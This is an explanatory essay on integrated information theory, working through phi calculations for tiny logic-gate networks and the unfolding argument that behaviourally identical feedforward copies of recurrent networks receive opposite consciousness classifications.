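# Functionally equivalent networks that integrated information theory classes differently

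## How integrated information theory decides whether a network is conscious

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. Tononi starts from experience, whereas most scientific theories of consciousness start from the brain or behaviour and look for whatever accompanies experience. He lists the properties he thinks every experience has and asks what a physical system must be like to have them too. He answers that a system is conscious to the degree that its parts constrain one another as a single whole. A quantity called phi measures that degree.

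Phi depends on how the parts of a system act on each other, regardless of what the system does externally. Two networks can therefore respond identically to every input even though, according to the theory, one is conscious and the other is not. Tononi and his colleagues state that this follows from their theory, and several critics have treated it as a reason to reject the theory. Anyone can check these classifications by hand for very small networks, because the calculation uses only probabilities and logarithms.

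### Units, gates and wiring

The networks in this literature consist of binary units, each either ON (1) or OFF (0). At each time step, a rule sets each unit's new state based on the states of certain units one step earlier. The rules are usually logic gates. A COPY unit repeats the last state of its single input. An AND unit turns ON if all its inputs were ON, an OR unit if at least one was, and a two-input XOR unit if exactly one was. Rules can also be noisy. For example, a COPY unit with a reliability of 0.75 repeats its input three times out of four and takes the opposite state otherwise. According to *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025), the typical example has three to six units, partly because the calculations quickly become impossible for larger networks.

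A transition table lists the state that follows each possible state of the whole network or, if the units are noisy, the probability of each state that might follow. Here are the tables for two networks of two units, A and B.

| Present state (A, B) | Next state if A and B copy each other | Next state if A keeps its own state and B copies A |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
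| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The left-hand network is recurrent because it contains a loop in which A and B influence each other. The right-hand network is feedforward because A influences B but B does not influence A. Its unit A also has a self-connection, meaning that A's next state depends on its current state, but this does not form a loop through other units. The wiring can be worked out from a complete table. For example, in the right-hand column, changing B alone never changes A's next state, so there is no working connection from B to A.

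### From six properties of experience to a test for networks

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, by Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), sets out the current form of the theory. They start from six axioms, properties they take to be true of every conceivable experience. Experience exists. It is intrinsic, meaning that it exists for whoever has it and not for an onlooker. It is specific, in that it is this experience and no other. It is unitary, a whole that cannot be divided into separate experiences. It is definite, with just these contents, no more and no fewer. And it is structured, with parts that are related to each other, as when someone sees a book lying on a blue table. (Older accounts, such as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, have five axioms because they treat being intrinsic as part of existence.) Barrett,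 Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, observe that definiteness, which will be important later, is the only axiom that is not obvious from introspection, though they think it a reasonable assumption.

IIT then turns each axiom into a requirement on physical systems. Physical existence, in IIT, means having cause-effect power, the ability both to be changed by something and to change something. Intrinsic existence requires a system to have this power over itself, specificity requires the power to pick out one particular past and future state, unity requires that no division of the system into parts preserve the power, and so on. Albantakis and colleagues present this translation as an inference to a good explanation, not a deduction, and it is disputed whether the axioms lead to only one formula.

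### The calculation

The calculation begins with a candidate, which is any set of units that might form a conscious whole. It treats units outside the candidate as background and holds them fixed in their current state.

Take the row of the transition table for the candidate's current state. It gives the probability p of each possible next state. Now compare p with q, the probability which that same next state would have if the candidate were equally likely to start from any of its states. The product

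p × log₂(p / q)

is the intrinsic information that the current state carries about that next state. The logarithm measures how far the current state raises the next state's probability above chance. The factor p in front shrinks the result when probability spreads over several outcomes. The next state with the highest product is the candidate's effect state. A matching calculation runs backwards in time. It uses Bayes' rule, again with all past states equally likely beforehand, to select a cause state.

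The assumption of equal likelihood is closer to an experimental protocol than to a guess about how often each state occurs. Albantakis and colleagues want a measure that belongs to the system and does not vary with what an observer has seen it do, so they imagine setting the network into every possible state in turn and recording what follows.

Next come the cuts. A partition divides the candidate into two or more parts and, for each part, severs the connections coming in from the rest, the connections going out, or both. Severing a connection means replacing its signal with a fair coin: the receiving unit's next state becomes an average over both values that the sender might have had. The effect state now has some new probability, p_cut, and the loss is

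p × log₂(p / p_cut).

The same partition also causes a loss on the cause side, and only the smaller of the two losses counts. Albantakis and colleagues justify this with a principle used throughout the theory, that "nothing exists more than the least it exists".

The calculation repeats this for every partition to find where the network is least unified, since the whole is no more unified than its weakest point. A partition that severs many possible connections usually loses more than one that severs few, so comparing raw losses would tend to favour cutting off single units, even when the network has an obvious weak point elsewhere. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides each loss by the number of possible connections the partition severs and chooses the partition with the lowest ratio. That partition's original loss, not the ratio, is system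 phi (φs), measured in ibits, or intrinsic bits.

The search through partitions makes the method impractical for large networks. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) estimates that it takes on the order of n factorial steps for n units. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as saying that the network of a worm with 302 neurons could be cut into parts in about 10^467 ways. Barrett and colleagues say that nobody has calculated phi for any real physical system, and they argue that it is not well defined for such systems. Arguments about which networks IIT classes as conscious therefore rely on tiny or very regular networks.

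### Two units by hand

Suppose A and B copy each other and both are ON. The next state must be 1, 1, so p is 1. If the network were equally likely to start in any of its four states, it would reach 1, 1 a quarter of the time, so q is ¼. The intrinsic information is 1 × log₂(1 / ¼), which is 2 ibits. The calculation for the past also gives 2 ibits, because only 1, 1 leads to 1, 1.

With two units, there are only three possible cuts. Severing the connection from B to A makes A's next state a coin toss, while B's stays certain. The probability of 1, 1 drops from 1 to ½, a loss of 1 ibit across one possible connection. Severing the connection from A to B gives the same loss. Severing both makes both units coin tosses, so the probability falls to ¼ and the loss is 2 ibits across two possible connections. All three cuts therefore have the same ratio of loss to possible connections, which is 1.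 Albantakis and colleagues break such ties by choosing the partition with the largest loss before dividing by the number of possible connections, so the pair has a system phi of 2 ibits. Without this rule, it could equally have been 1. That makes comparing scores between networks a little awkward, but it doesn't affect whether a score is zero.

Now suppose A keeps its own state while B copies A, again with both units ON. The next state is certain to be 1, 1. Severing the connection from A to B lowers the probability of 1, 1 to ½, so this cut produces a loss. But the list of partitions also includes the one that severs only the direction from B to A. Averaging A's next state over both values of B changes nothing, because A's next state never depended on B. The probability of 1, 1 after this cut is still 1, so the loss is 1 × log₂(1 / 1) = 0. The cause side also gives 0 by the same reasoning,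 so system phi for the pair is zero.

The same reasoning applies to any feedforward network of more than one unit, whatever its gates. Some group of units in the network receives nothing from the rest, so a cut in the direction from the rest to that group changes no probability in the table. The loss is therefore zero, however many units the network has and however sophisticated they are. More generally, Albantakis and colleagues note that system phi is zero unless the network is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow the arrows from any unit to any other.

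The one-way pair scores zero because cuts have a direction. If every cut severed both directions, the pair would lose something and score above zero. Marshall and colleagues defend directional cuts by arguing that a unit belongs to a whole only if it both affects the rest and is affected by it. A unit that only receives input has no effect on what the others do next. This argument gives a reason for directional cuts rather than just stipulating them, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that experience requires two-way influence.

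Although the pair scores zero, a unit within it can score above zero on its own. A single unit has no parts to separate, so all of its intrinsic information counts as integrated. Unit A, which keeps its own state without noise, therefore scores 1 ibit alone in the 2023 formalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two elements as the minimum for a conscious system, but it describes an earlier version of the theory. The newer versions have no such minimum.

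### Complexes and exclusion

Among candidate sets of units that overlap, only the one with the highest system phi is conscious. This rule is called exclusion, and the set it selects is called a complex. Without exclusion, every set with positive system phi would be conscious. A network of any size has many overlapping sets with positive system phi, so a single brain would contain an enormous number of nearly identical minds, which the axiom of definiteness rules out.

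To find the complexes, Marshall and colleagues score every set of units, select the one with the highest score, discard every set that overlaps it, and repeat with the remaining sets. If two overlapping sets tie for the highest score, both are discarded. They apply this procedure to a network of eight noisy units. Units A to E form a ring of strong connections, with weaker connections across it. F mostly copies itself, while G and H mostly copy each other, very unreliably. The procedure finds three complexes: F alone with 0.49 ibits, the ring of five with 0.12, and the pair G and H with 0.06.

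If we build the ring by starting with A and adding its neighbours one at a time, intrinsic information rises at every step. System phi stays low through the first four units because one can always cut the inputs to the newest unit without cutting a strong connection. When E closes the ring, every cut breaks a strong connection, and system phi rises sharply. Adding F, G or H to these five units lowers it again, because the larger system can be cut where the new unit joins the ring. F alone, which copies itself, has four times the system phi of the ring, but this doesn't rule the ring out because the two share no units. The theory uses system phi to decide where the borders of a conscious thing lie, not to measure how much experience it has.

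The same competition applies to the grain of description, for instance whether the units are neurons or groups of neurons, and whether a step lasts a millisecond or a second. It also applies to people in a discussion, an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They integrate information as a group, but much less than each brain does alone, so according to the theory the individuals are conscious and the group is not. After surgery that disconnects the cerebral hemispheres, a patient may, on the theory, contain two complexes.

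### Versions of phi

Tononi and his colleagues have revised the formula several times, and a phi value without a version attached to it means very little.

*On a Model for Integrated Information* (2010) describes the measure that Tononi used around 2008, now known as IIT 2.0, as the information that a system generates through the interaction of its parts, in passing from one state to the next, beyond what the parts generate independently. In practice, the measure considered only splits into two parts, and only causes, not effects. It can give a feedforward network a positive score. Suppose that B copies A while something outside the pair drives A. B's present state then gives one bit of information about A's past state, but neither unit's present state gives any information about its own past, so the pair scores 1 bit. The rule that feedforward networks score zero therefore came later than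 the theory itself. Exclusion in its present form also came later. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) points out that IIT 2.0 defined a complex as a set of elements that produces integrated information, and that only IIT 3.0 explicitly required a local maximum.

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) introduced the third version of the theory. This version made exclusion an axiom, required effects as well as causes, and used directional cuts. It also changed the order of the calculation. One first lists the causes and effects that every subset of units specifies, then measures how much of that whole structure the least damaging cut destroys. The resulting number, Φ, was used both to identify the conscious system and to measure how conscious it is.

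The fourth version, which Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues published in a journal in October 2023, uses different quantities for those purposes. System phi, the one worked out by hand above, identifies the complex, and structure phi (Φ) measures how much consciousness it has. To calculate structure phi, one works out what cause and effect each subset of the complex's units specifies within the complex, and how much of this is lost under even the least damaging cut. If anything is lost, the subset is a "distinction", and the amount lost is its value. Where the causes or effects of several distinctions concern the same units in the same states, the distinctions form a "relation", which has its own value. Structure phi is the sum of the values of all the distinctions and relations.

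System phi and structure phi can differ greatly. Albantakis and colleagues calculate both for a ring of six slightly noisy units that copy their neighbours. The ring is a complex with a system phi of 1.74 ibits, but only single units in it specify anything, and its structure phi is just 7.65. Another six-unit network, a lattice in which each unit weighs its inputs differently, has 24 distinctions, more than 600,000 relations and a structure phi of 6,747. The number of possible relations grows so quickly with network size that a modest difference in wiring can make two networks' structure phi differ by orders of magnitude.

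A further revision directly affects logic-gate examples. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) consider a unit that copies itself without error. An experimenter could set it to 0 or 1 and see a difference. But when left alone in state 1, the unit has only one possible next state, so in their view it has no alternatives among which to make a difference to itself. They add a quantity called intrinsic differentiation, −log₂ p, which is zero whenever the effect state is certain, and they cap system phi at its value. With this cap, a self-copying unit's system phi peaks at 0.427 ibits when its reliability is 0.744 and falls to zero at perfect reliability.

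Under this revision, every network of error-free gates scores zero, including the two mutual copiers. The copiers score above zero again once they become unreliable. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, finds 0.658 ibits for the pair at a reliability of 0.75. This can be checked by hand, since p is now 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.5625, and q is still ¼, which gives 0.5625 × log₂(2.25), or 0.658. The tie between cuts is resolved as before, and the result is below the new cap of 0.83. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in the journal version of their paper, add that alternatives need not come from noise in the smallest parts. One state of a large unit can correspond to many arrangements of small ones, which leaves the large unit's future partly undetermined even when the small ones behave almost deterministically. So the revision does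 not automatically rule out consciousness in every physical machine built from reliable components. But much of the published work on deterministic circuits uses earlier versions of the theory, so its calculations no longer give the theory's current values.

### Three grades of sameness

When people say that two networks "do the same thing", they can mean at least three things, and IIT treats them very differently.

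The weakest kind of functional equivalence is input-output equivalence, in which the networks give the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever happens inside them. State equivalence is stronger. Two networks are state-equivalent if their internal states can be paired so that each transition in one network matches a transition between the corresponding states in the other. The strongest kind requires the networks to have the same labelled transition table, in which the states of the individual units match as well. Albantakis stresses that networks can share their input-output behaviour, or even their whole-system dynamics, and still differ in system phi.

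Two units are enough to show it. When A and B copy each other, the states 0, 0 and 1, 1 stay put, while 0, 1 and 1, 0 alternate. Now take a different network, in which A keeps its own state and B becomes the XOR of A and B. Here 0, 0 and 0, 1 stay put, while 1, 0 and 1, 1 alternate. Each network has two states that stand still and two that alternate, so after relabelling their dynamics are identical. But the second network has no connection from B to A. On the 2023 version the first scores 2 ibits and the second scores zero. (On the 2026 revision both score zero, since neither contains any noise.)

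The two networks match because the second encodes the states of the first differently. In the first network, two units swap states, so whether their states differ never changes. In the second, A stores whether the original two units differ, and B stores the state of the original A. The new A therefore needs no input from B, so the wiring has no loop between the two units, even though the sequence of states is preserved.

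Renaming the units, or swapping ON and OFF for one unit throughout, changes none of the probabilities in the calculation, so phi stays the same. Phi changes when a relabelling mixes units together, as this one does, because the cuts run between units, and dividing the same states among units differently changes where the cuts can be made.

The labelled transition table and the current state together determine phi. Every probability in the formula comes from the table, and Albantakis and colleagues leave no role for the intrinsic properties of the material, so neurons and transistors with the same table would have the same phi. But phi depends on the whole table, not just the row for the current state. Tanabe compares a ring of three noisy copiers with a network in which two units copy each other and a third copies itself. Every unit is ON and has a reliability of 0.75. From that state, the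 two networks have the same probability of reaching any given next state, yet the ring has a phi of 0.494 ibits and the other network, taken as a whole, has a phi of zero. Their tables differ only in rows for states that neither network is in.

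## A recurrent network and its feedforward copy

In 2014, Oizumi and colleagues in Tononi's own group introduced the third version of the theory and presented two networks with the same behaviour and opposite classifications. The first network is recurrent and forms a complex in every state. In the state they draw, it has a Φ of 0.76 by the 2014 formula, and 17 subsets of its units specify causes and effects within it. The second is feedforward and has many more units and connections. It gives the same outputs for the same inputs, but its Φ is zero. The outputs match for at least four time steps, which they count as 9⁴ (6,561) input states.

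A recurrent network can keep information by passing it round a loop. The copy has no loops, so Oizumi and colleagues give it delay chains. A chain of four units, each copying the one before it, keeps a unit's state available for four steps, and later units combine the states held in the different chains. Because the extra layers take time, Oizumi and colleagues also assume that signals move faster through the start of the copy than through the original.

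Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, apply the same reasoning to people. They write that a feedforward system that reproduced the input-output behaviour of a human brain would pass the Turing test but would still be a "perfect" zombie, with no experience. They limit this claim to computations "bounded by a maximal time step".

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) generalised the example. They argue that every recurrent network can be replaced by a feedforward network with the same input-output behaviour, which they call "unfolding", and conclude that IIT is either false or scientifically untestable. IIT's proponents dispute the conclusion but accept that the replacement is possible. In the 2023 version of the theory, Albantakis and colleagues still state that a feedforward system can implement the behaviour of any discrete recurrent system, meaning one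 that moves between separate states in separate steps.

### Unrolling a network in time

The most direct way to build the feedforward copy is to give every time step its own set of units. Suppose the recurrent network has two units, A and B, and an input that is 0 or 1 at each step. A's next state is the XOR of B's state and the input, and B copies A. When the input is 0, A and B copy each other, and the system phi is 2 ibits under the 2023 version of the theory. It is still 2 ibits when the input is 1, which makes A take the opposite of B's state.

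To unroll the network, build one pair of units for the start and one more for each step. Call them A₀ and B₀, A₁ and B₁, and so on. Each pair follows the original rules but reads from the pair before it:

Aₖ = Bₖ₋₁ XOR input k

Bₖ = Aₖ₋₁

Signals move forward one layer per step. The input line branches to the A unit in every layer, so the first input acts on the starting state as it passes into layer 1, the second acts on the result as it passes into layer 2, and so on. Every layer receives every input, but only one layer at a time holds the run that began in the starting layer. Here is a run of four steps.

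| Step | Input | State of the recurrent pair (A, B) | Units of the copy that hold this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0, 0 | A₀, B₀ |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | A₁, B₁ |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | A₂, B₂ |
| 3 | 1 | 0, 0 | A₃, B₃ |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 0 | A₄, B₄ |

For T steps, the copy has 2T units plus the two in the starting layer. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the general case. A network of n units running for T steps becomes a feedforward network of n(T + 1) units, and every final state has exactly the same probability in both. The units can be noisy, as long as each unit's noise is independent of the others'.

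Under the 2026 revision, A and B score zero if they are free of error, as does their copy. If noise makes the units somewhat unreliable, the original scores above zero again, but the copy still scores zero.

"Unrolling" can also mean redrawing a network's diagram, which leaves phi unchanged. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, explain that one can draw the successive states of a small recurrent network side by side, so that the diagram looks like a large feedforward network, but the device is still the small one. Phi changes only if someone builds the network in the diagram, with separate units for each step. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) describes how the recurrent and unfolded versions of a two-variable machine differ physically, even though no test of their inputs and outputs can distinguish them. The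 recurrent machine keeps overwriting the same two registers, while the unfolded one computes each value once, in its own place, and never overwrites it.

### Approximating the behaviour instead

Doerig and colleagues construct their copies differently, considering only the function the original computes and not how it works. They rely on two theorems. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1989 that multilayer feedforward networks are universal approximators. Roughly, for any well-behaved function from inputs to outputs, some such network approximates it as closely as one likes. Schäfer and Zimmermann (2006), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Are Universal Approximators*, proved a similar result for recurrent networks. So if a recurrent network recognises images, or turns one set of nerve impulses into another, some feedforward network can do the same to any desired accuracy short of an exact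 match.

These theorems establish that a suitable network exists, but not that it is small, and they don't give its wiring or describe what happens inside it. The feedforward theorem covers functions of a fixed-size input, whereas in a recurrent network, as Schäfer and Zimmermann point out, the next state can depend on the inputs from all previous steps. To apply the feedforward theorem to a continuing stream of input, one has to decide how much of the past to include.

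Some guarantees for recurrent networks also cover only a finite time. In *Universal Simulation of Stable Dynamical Systems by Recurrent Neural Nets*, Hanson and Raginsky note this limit in earlier results for continuous-time networks and extend the guarantee to infinite time, but only for systems that are stable in a certain sense. *Recurrent neural network approximation theory* (2025), a doctoral thesis, proves that recurrent networks can approximate certain classes of systems that map input sequences to output sequences, with arbitrarily small worst-case error. Neither result implies that a feedforward network could do the same indefinitely.

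As a practical example, Doerig and colleagues also note that both feedforward and recurrent networks have learned to play Atari video games better than people. This is weaker evidence than the theorems, since two networks with similar scores may press different buttons in the same situations.

The replacement also works in reverse. Doerig and colleagues insert a recurrent device with high phi into a feedforward network, then add feedforward layers that undo the device's computation. The outputs stay the same, but the network now contains a complex with the device's phi.

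### An implant and a whole brain

In the best-known illustration from *The Unfolding Argument*, a surgeon replaces the brain's sound-processing areas, which are recurrent, with a feedforward implant. The implant receives the same nerve impulses as those areas did and sends out the same impulses they would have sent. The rest of the brain works as before, and the person behaves as before, still saying things like "I hear the drizzle of the rain". Any experiment on which sounds the person consciously hears would give the same results as before the operation.

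In an older thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers, electronic parts replace a person's neurons one at a time. Using it against IIT requires an adjustment, because a replacement neuron with the same connections leaves the feedback in place. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) therefore moves the replaced neurons and the connections between them to an external computer, so that the physical loops gradually disappear. The implant instead removes the loops of a whole region at once.

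Doerig and colleagues concede in a footnote that sound processing may not be separable enough from the rest of the brain for this to work. Separability also matters for phi. An implant that is feedforward inside can still be part of a loop if it sends signals to areas that send signals back to it. The implant and those areas together could then be strongly connected, so IIT would not automatically exclude the implant from the person's complex. Under IIT, the implant's phi is guaranteed to be zero only when the implant is considered alone or is not part of such a loop.

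They answer the worry about isolation by unfolding the whole brain. A "feedforward brain" would describe seeing red and having memories exactly as a person does. It would show the same patterns of waking and sleep, and the same results in laboratory tests such as binocular rivalry, where each eye sees a different image and the reported image switches every few seconds. Unfolding the whole brain removes the problem of loops through neighbouring areas, but it makes the copy far larger and requires it to last much longer.

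### How far the match reaches

The copy of A and B can stop matching the recurrent pair once there are more steps than layers. Suppose that the copy has four layers after the starting one, that every layer begins at 0, 0, that the starting layer stays there, and that an observer always reads the last layer. For the first four steps, the last layer matches the recurrent pair. At the fifth step, the recurrent A is the XOR of the first, third and fifth inputs. But the copy's last layer reflects only the four most recent inputs, so A₄ is the XOR of just the third and fifth. The first input in the table is 1, so the copy gets the fifth step wrong whatever the fifth input is.

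Adding layers postpones the error, but no finite number of layers prevents it, because the state of the recurrent pair always depends on the first input. In many other networks, the influence of old inputs fades. For example, if a unit with values between 0 and 1 moves halfway towards its input at every step, the latest input has a weight of one half, the one before has a quarter, and all those more than twenty inputs back add up to less than a millionth. A copy that covers the last twenty inputs therefore stays accurate to within a millionth for as long as it runs. Every experiment also ends, so a copy that covers the whole session is enough even when the original has unlimited memory.

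The feedforward copy can match the recurrent network exactly if the units are binary, but usually only approximately if their values are continuous. Small errors can then grow with each step. If each step doubles an error, fifty steps multiply it by about 10¹⁵. For a fixed number of steps, making each layer accurate enough will always keep the final error small. An experiment would be unlikely to detect the remaining error, since people's responses vary from trial to trial.

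A step is harder to define in a brain. *Time consciousness* (Kent and Wittmann, 2021) attributes much of the controversy to treating time as discrete. Unfolding adds layers in space and presupposes that an input arrives at one moment and an output leaves at a later one. The brain has no common clock to define these moments. Anyone unfolding a brain would have to choose a step length, and halving it would double the number of layers.

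That makes the size of the copy partly a matter of choice, but a rough estimate is possible. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If a single binary unit could stand in for each neuron and a step lasted a millisecond, a copy that worked for 300 milliseconds would need about 26 trillion units, and one that worked for 80 years would need about 2 × 10²³. Safron (2022), in *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, suggests that a system the size of the brain may require "supra-astronomical resources" to unroll for even hundreds of milliseconds. Unrolling layer by layer doesn't seem to require that much, even allowing for many units per neuron. But a copy that lists the answer for every possible input history grows exponentially. With one binary input, there are 2ᵀ possible histories over T steps, so a list with one unit per history needs more than a million units for 20 steps, compared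 with 42 for the layered copy of A and B.

Nobody in this dispute expects to find an unfolded brain. Doerig and colleagues accept that feedforward versions usually need many more neurons, though they count image recognition as an exception. They think brains are recurrent because brains must fit inside a skull and run on limited energy. Tononi and Koch similarly argue that when the number of elements is limited, evolution favours integrated brains because these fit more functions into each element. A few constructions avoid this increase in size, including the feedforward copies in Hanson and Walker's *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019), which also match the original network's internal states.

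A copy can also take few resources when it has little behavior to match. He and colleagues compare two networks of four noisy units. In the recurrent one, each unit takes the parity of the other three (ON if an odd number of them were ON), with reliabilities between 0.78 and 0.85, and phi is 0.28 bits in every state. The other is a chain where each unit after the first copies the one before it, with a reliability of about 0.697, and phi is zero. An experimenter sets one unit and reads an output two steps later. In both networks, the output equals the input with a probability of 0.578, whatever the starting states of the other units. In the recurrent network, each of those other states enters the result twice and cancels out, leaving only the input and the noise. The two networks give different results after one step or three. An experimenter who can also record a single interior unit needs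 about 17 trials, on average, to tell the networks apart with odds of 20 to 1.

Safron raises a different problem, that feedforward copies tend to diverge from their originals when someone interferes with them. Whether they do depends on the interference. If something flips B at the second step, flipping B₂ at the same moment has the same effect in the copy. But if a fault holds B at 0 from the second step onwards, the copy matches only if the same fault affects B₂, B₃ and every later B unit. Doerig and colleagues treat stimulation through electrodes or magnetic pulses as another input, which is reasonable, but the copy then needs a connection from that input to every layer. A copy designed only for ordinary inputs may well behave differently from the original when damaged or stimulated.

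### Connections that change

The networks described so far have fixed connections. In a brain, the strengths of connections change with use, which neuroscientists call plasticity. In *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* (preprint November 2025, journal publication June 2026), O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues argue that rapid plasticity breaks the equivalence, because a static feedforward network cannot capture what a recurrent network does when its connections depend on its history. Their proofs concern stability under perturbation, growth in complexity, and limits on resources, among other things.

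The objection has some force against a copy made from a snapshot of the connections. *Diverse perceptual biases emerge from Hebbian plasticity in a recurrent neural network* describes a model whose connections keep changing during a simulated session. At first, the network's activity stops representing a stimulus soon after it ends. After a few more trials, the activity still represents a particular stimulus intensity after the stimulus ends, and the changed connections bias the network's judgements. A copy with the connections frozen as they were at the start would lack these biases. An auditory implant with frozen connections would presumably also fail to reproduce the changes that occur as its owner gets used to new sounds.

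But a copy need not leave the changes out. In such models, the connection strengths follow a fixed rule, just as the neurons do, so one can count them as further states and unroll them too. Suppose that the connection from B to A has a strength w of 0 or 1. A's next state is now the XOR of the input and (w AND B), while B still copies A. The strength begins at 0 and switches permanently to 1 once A and B have been ON together. This is a crude form of Hebb's rule, that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together. The copy now needs three units per layer instead of two, with

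wₖ = wₖ₋₁ OR (Aₖ₋₁ AND Bₖ₋₁)

and with Aₖ reading wₖ₋₁ as well as Bₖ₋₁ and the input. None of the copy's own connections ever changes, yet it reproduces the plastic pair exactly for as many steps as it has layers.

A feedforward copy may have to be much larger if the recurrent network's connections change over time. *A computational framework for epigenetic plasticity in memory* describes a model of 50 neurons in which every neuron connects to every other and to itself. The strength of each connection grows with the product of the two neurons' activity and otherwise decays. The model therefore has 2,500 connection strengths in addition to 50 levels of activity, or 51 times as many variables per step, not counting its other variables. The strengths also decay 200 times more slowly than the activity, so a copy would have to cover roughly 200 times as much of the past. The extra variables and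 the longer history together make the copy about ten thousand times larger than a copy of the same network with fixed connections.

So a static feedforward network can reproduce a plastic recurrent one if the run has a fixed length and the strengths take a finite number of values. If the strengths are continuous, it can usually approximate the recurrent network as closely as one likes. A proof that no static feedforward network can reproduce a plastic recurrent one must allow unlimited time, require an exact match of continuous values, or limit the copy's size. But if time is unlimited, no feedforward network can copy even the original A and B, which have no plasticity. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) makes the related criticism that the proofs don't establish whether recurrence or plasticity causes the failure, or whether some other kind of substitute would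 succeed.

One could instead build a feedforward network and let its connections change, but this can bring back the loops that unfolding was supposed to remove. Under Hebb's rule, the strength of a connection depends on the activity of the neuron it feeds, and that activity depends on the strength of the connection. If the strengths count as units, the network is no longer feedforward, and its phi is no longer guaranteed to be zero. To keep phi at zero while its owner learns to recognise new voices, an implant would need a new layer for every step, with every connection strength represented in that layer.

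## The dilemma drawn from the feedforward copy, and the replies

A large enough feedforward copy can match a recurrent network for as long as an experiment lasts. Doerig and colleagues use this fact to argue against all causal structure theories, their name for theories that tie consciousness to how a system's parts act on each other. Besides IIT, their main example is recurrent processing theory, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's proposal that vision becomes conscious when higher visual areas send signals back to lower ones. Lamme holds that the first sweep of signals up from the eyes is unconscious.

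### Four premises and a choice

In outline, the premises are these:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field rest on people's reports of their experience.
2. For every recurrent system there are feedforward systems with the same input-output behaviour, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell two such systems apart unless it measures what happens inside them.
4. Nobody can treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the outset, because how the brain produces consciousness is the very thing in question.

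If the feedforward copy can be conscious, IIT is false, because according to the theory, consciousness requires loops. Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT lies outside science if its defenders deny that the copy is conscious, because no experiment could show whether the denial is correct.

The third premise rightly makes an exception for measurements of a system's insides, since a scanner could easily tell a recurrent brain from a feedforward one. The fourth premise rules out using that difference as evidence, and much of the later debate is about whether that is justified.

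Doerig and colleagues also charge IIT with circularity. If two robots behave identically but one has positive phi and the other zero, someone who insists that only the first is conscious can't point to anything the robots do, so their only reason for the belief is IIT itself. A supporter of recurrent processing theory could defend a different verdict in the same way, and so could supporters of different versions of phi, which disagree even about some feedforward pairs. Each theory would then have its own "consciousness", and we would have no way of choosing among them.

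The argument also applies to laboratory findings. When people consciously see a figure against a background, activity in their primary visual cortex rises after about 100 milliseconds because higher areas send signals back to it. This rise is absent under anaesthesia and when a second image masks the figure. Doerig and colleagues accept this result but deny that it supports Lamme's theory, since some feedforward network would give the same reports without any signals going back. They respond in the same way to the finding that proxies for phi are higher in waking people than in sleeping people. They allow that phi may be a good marker of consciousness in humans, because high phi tends to accompany efficient processing in brains, and human consciousness happens to accompany it too.

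The contents of experience raise a similar problem. Doerig and colleagues describe a feedforward network that performs a binocular rivalry task and reports seeing a cat. They again insert a recurrent device and cancel its effect on the output, but this time the device's structure is, according to IIT, the experience of smelling ham. The theory therefore implies that the network smells ham while still reporting a cat.

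This argument resembles the philosophical zombie argument, which starts from an imaginary being that is just like a person but has no experience. Doerig and colleagues point out two differences. The zombie argument, if it works, counts against every physical or functional explanation of consciousness, while theirs counts only against explanations by causal structure. Also, one can deny that zombies are possible, but a theorem shows that unfolded networks are. A third difference helps IIT. The feedforward copy, unlike a zombie in the usual sense, differs physically from the system it copies, so one can deny that the copy is conscious and still hold that physical facts settle which systems are conscious.

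The philosopher Ned Block drew the opposite conclusion from a similar case in 1978. He imagined the people of China acting as the neurons of one brain, with telephone calls in place of nerve signals. The whole would behave like a person, though more slowly. Block doubted that it would feel anything, and took this as a reason to doubt functionalism. The two cases have much the same structure, so neither seems decisive without some further reason to trust or distrust behaviour as a sign of feeling.

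### Whether functionalist theories escape

Doerig and colleagues think functionalist theories escape the unfolding argument because unfolding changes a network's wiring but not its function. They test this on global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a central system broadcasts it to many other parts of the brain. Accounts of the theory usually describe this workspace as a set of highly recurrent areas. Doerig and colleagues sketch a version without loops. Two feedforward networks each process one sense and pass their results to a third, which preserves them by copying each layer to the next. Other networks can read the contents at any layer, so the information is still available throughout the system. If a workspace theorist held that the loops themselves were necessary, the theory would become a causal structure theory and the argument would apply to it.

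This shows that unfolding can preserve a workspace, but there are other ways to replace a system while keeping its behaviour. For example, a device might have two sensors, each reading 0 or 1, and two outputs. The first output is 1 if at least one sensor reads 1, and the second is 1 if the sensors differ. In one design, both sensors write to a shared register, and two separate processes read it. In another, a table lists the outputs for each pair of readings: 0, 0 gives 0, 0; both 0, 1 and 1, 0 give 1, 1; and 1, 1 gives 1, 0. The two designs behave identically, but only the first has a workspace, though a very small one, because nothing in the second makes the sensor readings available to several processes.

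A vast table of this kind could, in principle, hold a conversation. A workspace theorist must then decide whether the table has a workspace. If it does, so does anything with the right behaviour, and the theory is about behaviour alone. If it does not, the theorist is calling one of two behaviourally identical systems unconscious because of its internal structure, which is what Doerig and colleagues object to in IIT.

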